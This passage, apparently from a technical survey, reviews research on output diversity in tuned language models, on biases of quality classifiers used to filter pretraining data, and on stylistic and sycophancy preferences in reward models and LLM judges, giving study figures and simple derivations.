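Most of the similarity is present before preference tuning. Fortier and colleagues call the later increases modest. That description fits the OLMo models better than the Tülu models, where preference tuning added about 0.09. The same prompts tended to produce the most uniform answers at every stage.

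The table cannot show whether instruction tuning created the similarity or uncovered it, because base models need different prompts. To find out, Fortier and colleagues trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught it the format but covered none of the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). When the trained model wrote 100 metaphors on each topic, the most common image still made up 39% of them on average.

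Adding one training example per topic that used the favorite image raised this to 69%. Adding one with an absurd image, such as time as a sandwich, did not teach the model to use it. The team concluded that tuning can amplify a favorite but not introduce one. That is too strong as a general rule, because the model did start using the sandwich image after five to seven copies, still less than 1% of the training examples.

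They also tested three base models directly. When Llama completed a metaphor about time from a plain prompt, its images ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's answer might, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 compared time to a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Metaphors for other topics converged less. For nostalgia, no single image appeared in more than 31% of any model's metaphors.

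Fortier and colleagues therefore attribute the favorites to pretraining. They suggest that instruction tuning brings them out by teaching the model to answer like an assistant, and strengthens any that appear in the tuning examples. This fits the experiments, but the team did not examine the pretraining data, and the favorite image sometimes differed between the base and tuned models.

The variety of the base models' output also depended on the prompt. Llama compared time to a river in 82% of cases when the prompt included three well-known metaphors, but in only 27% when it included three less conventional ones. A prompt template can therefore make a pipeline's output less varied than the model is capable of producing.

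### Comparing models with a crowd

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares generated text with comments people left under about 7,500 YouTube videos on news, pop culture and technology. The comments date from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in wide use. The paper reports over 2 million comments, though its counts by topic add up to about 1.1 million.

The researchers used 35 models from nine providers to write comments on the same videos, working from text about each video and matching the lengths of the human comments. In some runs one model wrote all the comments for a video, and in others up to about 15 models wrote them. In some runs the researchers also gave the models *aspects* to write about, such as a technical comparison or a joking reaction. They had found these aspects by grouping the human comments.

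The table gives the average difference in meaning between two comments on the same video, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

| Source of comments | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People | 0.65 |
| Several models, with aspects | 0.62 |
| One model, with aspects | 0.61 |
| Several models | 0.59 |
| One model, with varied decoding settings | 0.57 |
| One model | 0.56 |

Using several models closed a third of the gap between one model and people, while giving a single model aspects to cover closed more than half. Changing the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each word, barely helped and made the wording more repetitive. The team calls the overall gain from the new settings statistically insignificant, although its detailed tests found the 0.01 difference in this table significant.

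Comments from several models without aspects were slightly more varied than people's comments in features such as emotion, humor and formality, scoring 0.87 against 0.86. Generated comments could also match or exceed human variety in small sets, but they lost variety faster as the sets grew. Someone who reads only ten outputs may therefore not notice that a generator repeats itself over thousands.

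The success of aspects is partly built in, because they came from the human comments that served as the standard. Tripto and colleagues addressed this with newer videos, for which a language model proposed the aspects without seeing any comments. Several models with these aspects scored between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on the topic, while people scored between 0.63 and 0.65. The models apparently could write about more than they did by default, but needed to be told what to write about. (Mixing generators and guiding them as remedies, including their costs, comes later.)

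### Whether less variety means better quality

Variety is not valuable in itself, since random words would be the most varied text. A model that gives fewer kinds of answers may just have stopped giving bad ones.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by counting only outputs that were both different and good enough. They gave 108 open-ended programming tasks to Llama models at various stages of tuning and collected 32 programs per task from each model. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if all their results matched.

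Preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than base models or models with only instruction tuning. Much of the base models' apparent variety came from broken programs. But preference tuning still reduced variety in one respect, since the preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive than those of the instruction-tuned models.

A preference-tuned model can produce more distinct valid programs than an instruction-tuned model, even if it repeats itself more. Suppose each model writes 32 programs. The instruction-tuned model produces 8 valid programs, all different, while the preference-tuned model produces 28, of which only 14 are different. The preference-tuned model gives more variety from the same number of samples, but a pipeline with a filter can discard broken programs automatically. If generation takes little compute, the team could draw more samples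 from the instruction-tuned model and might end up with more variety, provided that its new valid programs kept differing. Shypula and colleagues leave open whether some kinds of model run out of new programs sooner than others.

Preference tuning had a similar overall advantage on 100 story prompts, but this evidence is weaker because the same LLM judged both the quality of the stories and their similarity. The programming test is also limited, because a program that runs may still be useless.

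In the YouTube study, two people rated both qualities from 1 to 5 for sets of ten comments, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Source of comments | Variety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 3.47 | 3.16 |
| Several models | 3.58 | 3.43 |
| Several models, with aspects | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| People | 4.12 | 3.97 |

The least varied source also had the lowest quality rating, the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. The raters agreed only moderately on quality and less on variety, and the small differences between people and the best generated sets were not statistically significant. Even so, nothing in these ratings suggests that a single model produced less varied but better comments.

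### What survives curation

A pipeline would lose little by using a narrow generator if its filters removed the extra variety anyway. Tripto and colleagues tested whether filters do this by combining the comments into longer documents and running them through a sequence of filters based on two industry pipelines, IBM's GneissWeb and NVIDIA's NeMo Curator.

1. The first filter looked for documents that shared long runs of words, and removed nothing.
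2. The second removed the least readable 1%.
3. The third removed documents with an unusual number of tokens for their length.
4. The fourth removed text that GPT-2, a small older language model, found unusually easy or hard to predict.
5. The last removed documents whose meaning nearly matched that of an earlier one, with a similarity above 0.95.

The filters kept the largest share of documents built from human comments and from comments that several models generated with aspects. Tripto and colleagues attribute this to the comments' variety, which is plausible because the last filter directly penalizes repetition. But the team built documents of about 200 words from human comments and from generated comments without aspects, and aimed for only 40 words when the comments had aspects. Length could affect several of the filters, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

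Documents that passed these filters also did not always score high on quality. A quality classifier placed most of the text generated without aspects in the middle tier, while human text was spread more widely across the tiers. A pipeline that kept only the upper tiers could therefore discard some of the variety in human text that the earlier filters had kept.

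## What quality classifiers keep and discard

A quality classifier sorts documents into its upper tiers based on what it learned to recognize. A traditional classifier learns to recognize whatever separates its reference set from ordinary web text.

### From a reference set to a cut-off

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, by researchers at Apple and the University of Oxford, describes the usual procedure.

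1. The team chooses a reference set. The study tried several, including OpenOrca (3 million prompts with answers from GPT models), KnowledgePile (1 million knowledge-heavy web documents) and ARC-Easy (about 2,250 school science questions).
2. An embedding model represents each document as 384 numbers.
3. A binary classifier, which sorts items into two classes, learns to tell reference documents from an equal number of web documents.
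4. The classifier gives every web document a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the document belongs to the reference set.
5. The team chooses a fraction k and keeps that share of the web documents, starting from the highest score.

The reference set is usually too small to train a language model on, so it only guides the selection. The builders give the classifier no definition of quality, so any difference that helps to separate the two collections can raise or lower a score, whether or not they care about it.

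OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. This bias remained when the researchers chose different OpenOrca documents, and disappeared only when they chose shorter web documents to compare them with. It did not appear when KnowledgePile was the reference set.

### Why the score ranks by a ratio

Let p_ref(x) be how common text of kind x is in the reference set, and p_web(x) how common it is on the web. The classifier trains on equal numbers of documents from each, so among the training documents of kind x, the share that came from the reference set is

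s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

A perfect classifier would give this score. Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_web(x) gives s = r/(1 + r), where r = p_ref(x)/p_web(x) is the ratio of reference density to web density. Because s increases with r, ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by r. Invented figures for three kinds of page illustrate the consequence.

| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | Ratio | Score |
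|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 10% | 5% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Step-by-step explanations | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.91 |
| Product listings | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Text scores higher for being unlike the web as well as for being like the reference set. Explanations score higher than news because they are so rare on the web, even though news is five times as common in the reference set.

The cut-off distorts the mix further. Every document above it gets the same selection weight, 1/k, and every document below it gets zero. If the cut-off falls between news and explanations, news disappears, although it makes up a tenth of the reference set. If the cut-off falls below both, they keep their web proportions, and news outnumbers explanations by 25 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. To reproduce the reference mix, a team would need to weight each kind of page by its share of the reference set divided by its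 share of the web, a method called importance sampling.

The derivation applies to classifiers that separate two collections, not to those that predict an LLM's ratings, such as FineWeb-Edu's.

### Better benchmark scores, worse fit to the reference set

To test what this does to a model, the Apple and Oxford researchers trained language models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets and different values of k, always keeping enough text to avoid repeating any. They measured accuracy on ARC-Easy and loss on the reference set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so it should fall if filtering makes the training data more like the reference set.

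Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. The exception was a reference set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy rose and then fell under the strictest filters, perhaps because they selected text that was too specialized. Loss on the reference set, however, fell under mild filtering and rose under strict filtering for every reference set except ARC-Easy. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

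Loss rises because some reference documents resemble ordinary web pages, so their ratio is low, and a strict filter discards the web pages most like them. To check this, the researchers sorted KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring group, and the average over all ten groups produced the U-shaped curve. In effect, the classifier also filters the reference set, because the pages it keeps resemble only the reference documents least like ordinary web pages.

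Further training on the top-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on the whole set did not. The top-scoring groups were also the closest to ARC-Easy in the embedding space.

Importance sampling produced lower loss on the reference set than the classifier did. Its benchmark accuracy was lower when the reference set was OpenOrca, but higher when it was ARC-Easy, the test itself. Matching a reference set closely therefore seems worthwhile when the set is a true sample of the target distribution, but discarding part of it can help when it is only a rough stand-in.

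*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* goes further and argues that filtered web text can be better training data than the reference set, even when reference data is plentiful. The researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web, then used this large set as a new reference set. They trained a second classifier to recognize it and kept the top 1% of the web. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new reference set.

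The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the new reference set was itself filtered web text. By the formula, every document in it has the same ratio, 1/0.2 = 5, so a perfect classifier could not rank one above another. The second ranking must come from the simple classifier's imperfections, which probably lead it to score documents higher when they lie further in the direction the first filter favored. The result may mostly show that a stricter cutoff raises accuracy, as the earlier experiments had already shown.

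The researchers also tested whether the score measures general quality. If it did, they reasoned, training on better text should help a model predict worse text too. When they damaged documents by shuffling their tokens, models trained on less damaged collections usually did better on the more damaged ones. The OpenOrca classifier's scores did not follow this pattern. Models trained on text from the middle of the score range predicted the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5%, and predicted the bottom 30% better than models trained on the bottom 30%. The researchers suggest that the middle may be more varied.

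### How far classifiers disagree

Two classifiers described as selecting for quality can choose different documents because different reference sets give different ratios. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) compared the FineWeb-Edu classifier with the one behind DCLM on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2021. The DCLM classifier's reference set combines instruction data with popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum.

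FineWeb-Edu's classifier and DCLM's classifier both chose only 10.1% of the 11.4 million documents that at least one of them rated as high quality. FineWeb-Edu's alone chose 35.4%, and DCLM's alone chose 54.4%. Of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to each selection, only 368 appeared on both lists. Dictionaries and encyclopedias ranked high on FineWeb-Edu's list, while LiveJournal, Medium and the fan site Fandom ranked high on DCLM's.

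Strict filters rarely overlap much. Across 13 snapshots, the two classifiers rated 8% and 11% of tokens as high quality. At those rates, two unrelated classifiers would agree on about 5% of the documents that either chose, and the most any two could agree on is about 73%. The actual agreement was 10%, which is much closer to chance than to the maximum. A pipeline that ran both filters in sequence would therefore discard nine tenths of the documents that at least one of them approved.

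Yet models trained on the two selections performed almost equally well. Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, with the same non-crawl text in every mix. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection averaged 59.0 on ten tests, and the one trained on DCLM's averaged 58.4. The team then combined DCLM's classifier with two of its own, giving each document the highest of its three ratings. This raised the share of tokens rated high-quality to 25%, and the average score was 59.4. Much of what a single classifier discards is apparently about as useful for these tests as what it keeps.

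Classifiers also keep different text than the hand-written rules that usually run before them. In the same 13 snapshots, the standard rules and a language-model filter removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would have rated highly. When the team exempted those tokens from the rules, the MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 57.5, while the average on the other tests hardly changed.

### How filters can multiply leaked test questions

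Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that a quality classifier works, but a classifier may raise those scores by keeping leaked test questions in the training data. Test questions often leak onto the web, where crawlers collect them, and a model trained on a leaked question may memorize the answer. *Gaperon* tested whether quality classifiers favor such text by hiding 35 benchmark questions, each with its solution, among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranking them all with four classifiers. The questions came from MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

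DCLM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. A filter that keeps only the top 5% would give leaked questions like these a selection weight of 1/0.05, making them about 20 times as frequent in the training data as before filtering.

DCLM's classifier probably ranked the questions high because short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning are common in its reference set and rare on the web. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high, though less consistently. The Gaperon team's classifier, which was trained on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, did not noticeably favor them.

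The team also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, a family of open models. It found the exact text of 1% of MMLU's questions in the first generation's data and 24% in the second's, which included text selected by DCLM's classifier. Filtering may not explain all of this increase, because the two datasets differed in other ways. The search also counted generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

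It is much less certain that leakage explains the classifiers' benchmark gains. Llama-3.1-8B scored 8.4 points higher on the MMLU questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the rest. But one of Gaperon's models, trained on text from the classifier that did not favor test questions, scored 6.2 points higher on them, so part of the gap may exist because those questions are easier. Su and colleagues also cite an analysis by DCLM's developers in which removing leaked questions from the training data raised the MMLU score. DCLM's data gave better MMLU results than FineWeb's, although FineWeb contained more leaked MMLU questions.

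### Whose writing scores low

A classifier trained on edited sources may also learn traits of the people who tend to write for them. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3 (2020), using Wikipedia, books and web pages recommended by Reddit users as the reference set. They scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers so they could compare writing in the same genre from different places.

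Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. The team separated these influences with a regression on 968 schools. A one-point rise in a school's average score, on a scale of 100, went with any one of these differences:

- an urban share of the population 14 percentage points higher
- a share of college-educated adults 17 percentage points higher
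- home values twice as high
- a school four times as large

Each effect is modest, and together the school and area characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample also covered only schools that used one website template. Subject mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The OpenOrca classifier, by contrast, gave longer text lower scores.

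The scores matched other measures of quality poorly. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had nearly the same distribution of scores. For 12,100 English-language exam essays, the question the student had answered predicted the score far better than the examiners' grade did.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended the approach to 10.3 million websites whose owners described themselves on an "about" page. They extracted each site's topic, location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation, then ran ten filters for quality or for English on another page from the same site. The table shows the extremes for four classifiers with different reference sets. If a classifier ignored topic, every figure would be 10%.

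| Reference set | Topic kept most often when only the top 10% of pages stay | Topic removed most often when only the bottom 10% go |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages recommended on Reddit | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Pages recommended on Reddit | News and media, 32% | Real estate, 20% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media, 28% | Blogs, 21% |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% |

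Occupations followed the same pattern. The classifier in the table's first row put 38% of news correspondents' pages in its top tenth and 33% of home inspectors' pages in its bottom tenth. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on average. (How much of a filter's benefit comes from this change in topics is a matter for a later section.)

Some expected biases did not appear. Lucy and colleagues expected organizations to score higher than individuals because organizations can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favored individuals, even within a topic. A country's wealth was not significantly related to its scores either.

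The filters' scores depended on the method as well as the reference set. One filter used a classifier trained on Wikipedia, while another measured how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia could predict a page's text. Their average scores for the 50 topics had a rank correlation of only 0.38.

Filters that only check whether a page is in English added a geographic bias. One of them removed pages linked to Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but contained names that led the filter to misclassify them. Pipelines normally run both a language filter and a quality filter, but the study tested each filter alone, so it does not show whether their biases add up or overlap.

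Different types of filter can also shift the balance between groups in opposite directions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of identifiable people seven filters removed from samples of Common Crawl. A classifier trained on the Reddit-recommended pages removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women. A widely used list of banned words removed 2.3% and 4.2%, respectively. If the two filters acted independently, together they would keep 54% of the mentions of men and 64% of those of women. The word list would offset only a little of the classifier's effect on the balance, and it would do so by removing a particular kind of text about women, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the word lists and toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor.

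### African American Language

Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's model was worse at predicting tweets in African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 training datasets for this variety, which they call African American Language. An automatic classifier flagged about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu as containing it. On these figures, the educational filter made such text about 30 times rarer, although both shares are small and the FineWeb figure comes from a sample.

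The team then ran 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on two equal amounts of web text. The classifier had linked one strongly to African American Language and the other strongly to White Mainstream English, the variety common in edited prose. Thirteen of the filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, so a formal reference set does not always produce this bias.

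It is hard to tell how much of this is a reaction to dialect, because the classifier often flags texts that aren't in dialect. Three native speakers checked texts it had flagged in C4, another web dataset. They found features of African American Language in 45% of the texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 31% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 and 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names. The test of 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8. If those texts contained as many false matches, some of the low scores were reasonable because the texts were junk.

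A second test avoided this problem by using texts from known sources. Of the 16 filters, 11 scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than song lyrics and tweets. But the test included no matching conversations in mainstream English, so it cannot show how the filters would treat the two varieties in otherwise similar text. The figure of 13 out of 16 also refers to average scores. A group's average does not determine how many of its texts pass a strict cut-off, as the calculations for groups with different spreads showed.

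Deas and colleagues suggest that sources may matter more than filters, because everyday conversation in African American Language is scarce online to begin with.

### Filtering pairs of images and text

Image datasets show the same kind of selection, but with a different score. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, turns images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared directly. Dataset builders use it to measure how well each image matches its caption, and they discard pairs with low similarity. This method has no explicit reference set, but its scores reflect the 400 million images with English text that CLIP was trained on.

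In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public collection for testing data filters, and kept the top-scoring 30%. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed, so their share would rise to about 57% after filtering. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

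Hong and colleagues used face-recognition software to study about 11,000 images that showed one face. Before filtering, 42.1% more images were labeled male than female. After filtering, the figure was 63.9%. The pass rates differed by only 3.8 percentage points, but the filter multiplied the male-to-female ratio by about 1.15. The researchers call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that a group already scarce in the raw data also has a lower pass rate. The multiplication rule applies here, with the web as the first stage and CLIP as the second.

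Groups with fewer images did not always have lower pass rates. When the team grouped the faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race, the images closest to those of Black people passed most often and the images closest to those of Asian people passed least often, although most of the images were closest to those of White people. All these labels are guesses by software with known errors, and differences in how people write captions on different websites could explain part of the gaps.

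### Benchmark gains and intended exclusions

The main reply to these findings is that filtering produces better models. FineWeb-Edu's gains on MMLU and ARC were large, and Su and colleagues found a similar benefit at the top of the score range. They divided the crawl into 20 bands by combined classifier score, took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters, and continued its training with extra text from one band at a time. The top band gave much better results than any other. The next seven bands hardly differed from one another, so within that range a higher score brought little benefit. (Whether much larger models need such filtering is a separate question, which comes later.)

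Benchmarks can show that a filter improved a model in some ways but miss the ways it made the model worse. Deas and colleagues point out that the standard tests use material such as academic exams and video captions, and are unlikely to contain African American Language. A model could therefore become much worse at understanding it without scoring lower. These tests could also mislead a team that wants fluent general prose. *Gaperon* reports that its models, trained on data filtered for linguistic quality, scored lower on benchmarks than many comparable models, yet an LLM judge usually preferred the text that its early models wrote, in both English and French. The paper lists other possible causes of the low scores, including the team's training code and data mix.

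Builders also exclude some text on purpose. C4's list of banned words reduced the share of documents flagged as African American Language from 0.11% to 0.07%. It removed many texts that native speakers considered unsuitable for a model to imitate or likely to reinforce stereotypes, but they still judged 29% of the sampled texts that remained to be inappropriate. The speakers agreed so little about which texts were stereotyped or inappropriate that no single list could have satisfied all of them. Lucy and colleagues add that some people would rather not have their writing in training data, and Gururangan and colleagues accept that every collection of text involves some selection.

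This defense works best for filters that remove what their builders intended, but quality classifiers are poor at removing toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the classifier trained on Reddit-recommended pages kept 55% of all sentences tested but 69% of those that toxicity filters or word lists had flagged. Some of the flagged sentences were probably harmless, since one list included the word "slave", which any history of slavery would contain. Even so, a team that relied on this classifier to clean its data would end up with a larger share of flagged sentences than it started with.

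## What reward models and judges favour when ranking

A small preference can matter far more in a ranker than in a filter, because a ranker selects only one answer per prompt. A lenient filter that slightly favours lists may still pass every decent answer, but a ranker with the same preference picks the list whenever the candidates are otherwise equally good.

### How a small preference decides the contest

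Suppose 30% of a generator's answers contain a list and the ranker always scores a list above plain prose. Best-of-8 returns prose only if all eight candidates are prose, which happens about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), so about 94% of selected answers contain a list.

Most real preferences are weaker and act more like a bonus added to the score. The table shows the effect of such a bonus if scores otherwise follow a normal distribution. The bonus is in standard deviations of the scores for a single prompt.

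| Bonus for a list | Share of best-of-8 winners with a list |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 1 | 62% |
| Lists always win | 94% |

More candidates strengthen the effect. With 64 per prompt, the bonus of 0.5 raises the share to about 58%.

The bonus's effect on ranking depends on its size relative to the spread of scores within a prompt, not across the dataset. This spread can be small because generators often give nearly the same answer many times, so a bonus that looks negligible across the dataset may decide most comparisons. Conversely, if difficult prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, length and score will be correlated across the dataset even if the ranker ignores length when it compares answers to one prompt.

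The reward model in *PIKA* (2025), a paper on building synthetic training data, mildly preferred longer answers. Given five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts, it chose the longest 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The chosen answers were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average.

LLM judges can show a stronger one. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, doubling an answer's length went with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings for the same question, and of up to 3 places in longer conversations. The analysis allowed for which model had written the answer, but longer answers may also have contained more useful information. (The study's main subject, judges that favor their own answers, belongs to the next section.)

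### How far best-of-n can move the distribution

Researchers usually measure the total shift by the *KL divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the selection weight over the selected answers. For best-of-n it is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

The limit is about 1.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for n = 8, 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64, so it grows slowly as a team adds candidates.

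Many papers used this formula as the exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a generator has two equally likely answers and the ranker prefers one of them. Drawing more candidates can at most double the preferred answer's frequency, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

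If no two different answers have the same score, the chance that best-of-n returns a particular answer is exactly Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the share of the generator's output that scores no higher than that answer and G is the share that scores lower. The bound is close to the true value when every answer is improbable, as with long texts, because the n candidates are then nearly always different.

The bound still allows a large bias in any one feature. A single feature cannot shift more than the text as a whole, but raising the share of texts with lists from 30% to 94% takes only 0.93 nats, and the limit for n = 8 is 1.2. The bound also depends only on n. A ranker that gave each text a fixed random score would move the distribution of long texts about as far as a perfect judge of quality would.

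### Five biases tested with matched pairs

To find out what a ranker rewards, researchers need answers that differ in one feature and little else. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such pairs for five features:

- length, meaning extra words that add little
- structure, meaning lists in place of prose
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
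- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

The researchers used 100 questions per feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

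The team then tested four reward models, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs.

The models preferred lists more strongly than any other feature, choosing the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs. Lists also produced the least disagreement between reward models and people, only about 15%, because people usually liked them too. Preference rates alone can miss disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, yet they disagreed with people on roughly 40% of the pairs. A dataset ranked by such a model could contain the right amount of agreement with users,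 but in the wrong answers. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can slightly improve its training accuracy by learning to favour jargon, and then favour it even where it adds nothing.

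On the matched pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the opposite signs matter more because they mean that, on average, the model favoured features that people mildly disliked.

With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about ten points, and the rewrites may exaggerate a feature more than a generator normally would. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on ordinary chatbot answers from Arena, a site where people vote between two answers. They selected pairs in which people voted against the answer favoured by style. The reward models agreed with the human vote in only 20% to 51% of these pairs, but these figures do not describe accuracy on typical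 pairs because the team selected for this conflict.

### Which biases persist in recent reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested an older, DeBERTa-based reward model and four newer ones that were at or near the top of a public leaderboard. To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, whose answers can be made longer without changing whether they are correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

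| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

If padding made no difference, the two columns would match. The older model has the familiar bias towards long answers, but the newer ones are biased towards short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing one bias can also strengthen another.

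The reversal does not extend to every kind of prompt. On a general benchmark, the two Llama-based models still tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.37. But those figures pool different prompts. When the team drew 64 candidates for each of several hundred everyday requests, the correlation within a prompt had an average magnitude of only 0.10 across the five reward models. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, picking the highest-scoring of 64 candidates with that correlation would shift the average length by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

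The bias against expressions of doubt was larger. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The models also generally preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. Ranking with these models would therefore tend to remove expressions of doubt from the data, including justified ones.

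To test whether reward models favor agreement with users, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. With the suggestion added, the reward models favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older model did worst, but AllenAI-Llama, one of the newer ones, reached 58%. Accuracy also depended on the correct option's position in a list. The older model favored the last option, while the newer ones tended to favor the first.

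The most unusual finding is that the reward can correlate with how closely an answer matches a particular language model's style. The team took 4,800 answers written by 24 models and measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, some of which may also have written answers. An answer counted as being in one model's style if it was more predictable to that model than to the rest of the ten. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in size, but for individual models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

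A correlation of 0.3 within each prompt would shift the answers that best-of-8 selects by about 0.4 standard deviations towards or away from that model's style. The measured correlations pool many prompts, so the effect within a prompt could be smaller. They also do not separate style from quality, and an answer that resembles a stronger model's writing may score higher because it is better. Even so, a team that mixes generators for variety should check whether the ranker keeps choosing the same one.

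Written instructions do not reliably remove such preferences from LLM judges. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), three judge models compared answers under a constitution that discouraged sycophancy, and the researchers estimated how much each judge rewarded various qualities. A Gemma model still rewarded sycophancy, while the estimated reward for it was near zero for a Qwen model and negative for GPT-OSS.

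### When optimization increases a behavior

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows why comparing average scores, such as those of sycophantic and corrective answers, is not enough to test a ranker. Its analysis covers both best-of-n and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly.

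Let U be the share of the generator's answers to a prompt that score no higher than a given answer. If there are no ties, best-of-n selection multiplies that answer's probability by n × Uⁿ⁻¹. A behavior therefore becomes more common exactly when Uⁿ⁻¹ is higher on average among answers that show it than among answers that don't. RLHF instead multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of optimization.

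Both weights depend more on the very highest scores as optimization gets stronger. With 64 candidates, an answer at the 99th percentile becomes 34 times as common, while one at the 90th percentile becomes one-twelfth as common, so most of the answers that determine the average score no longer matter.

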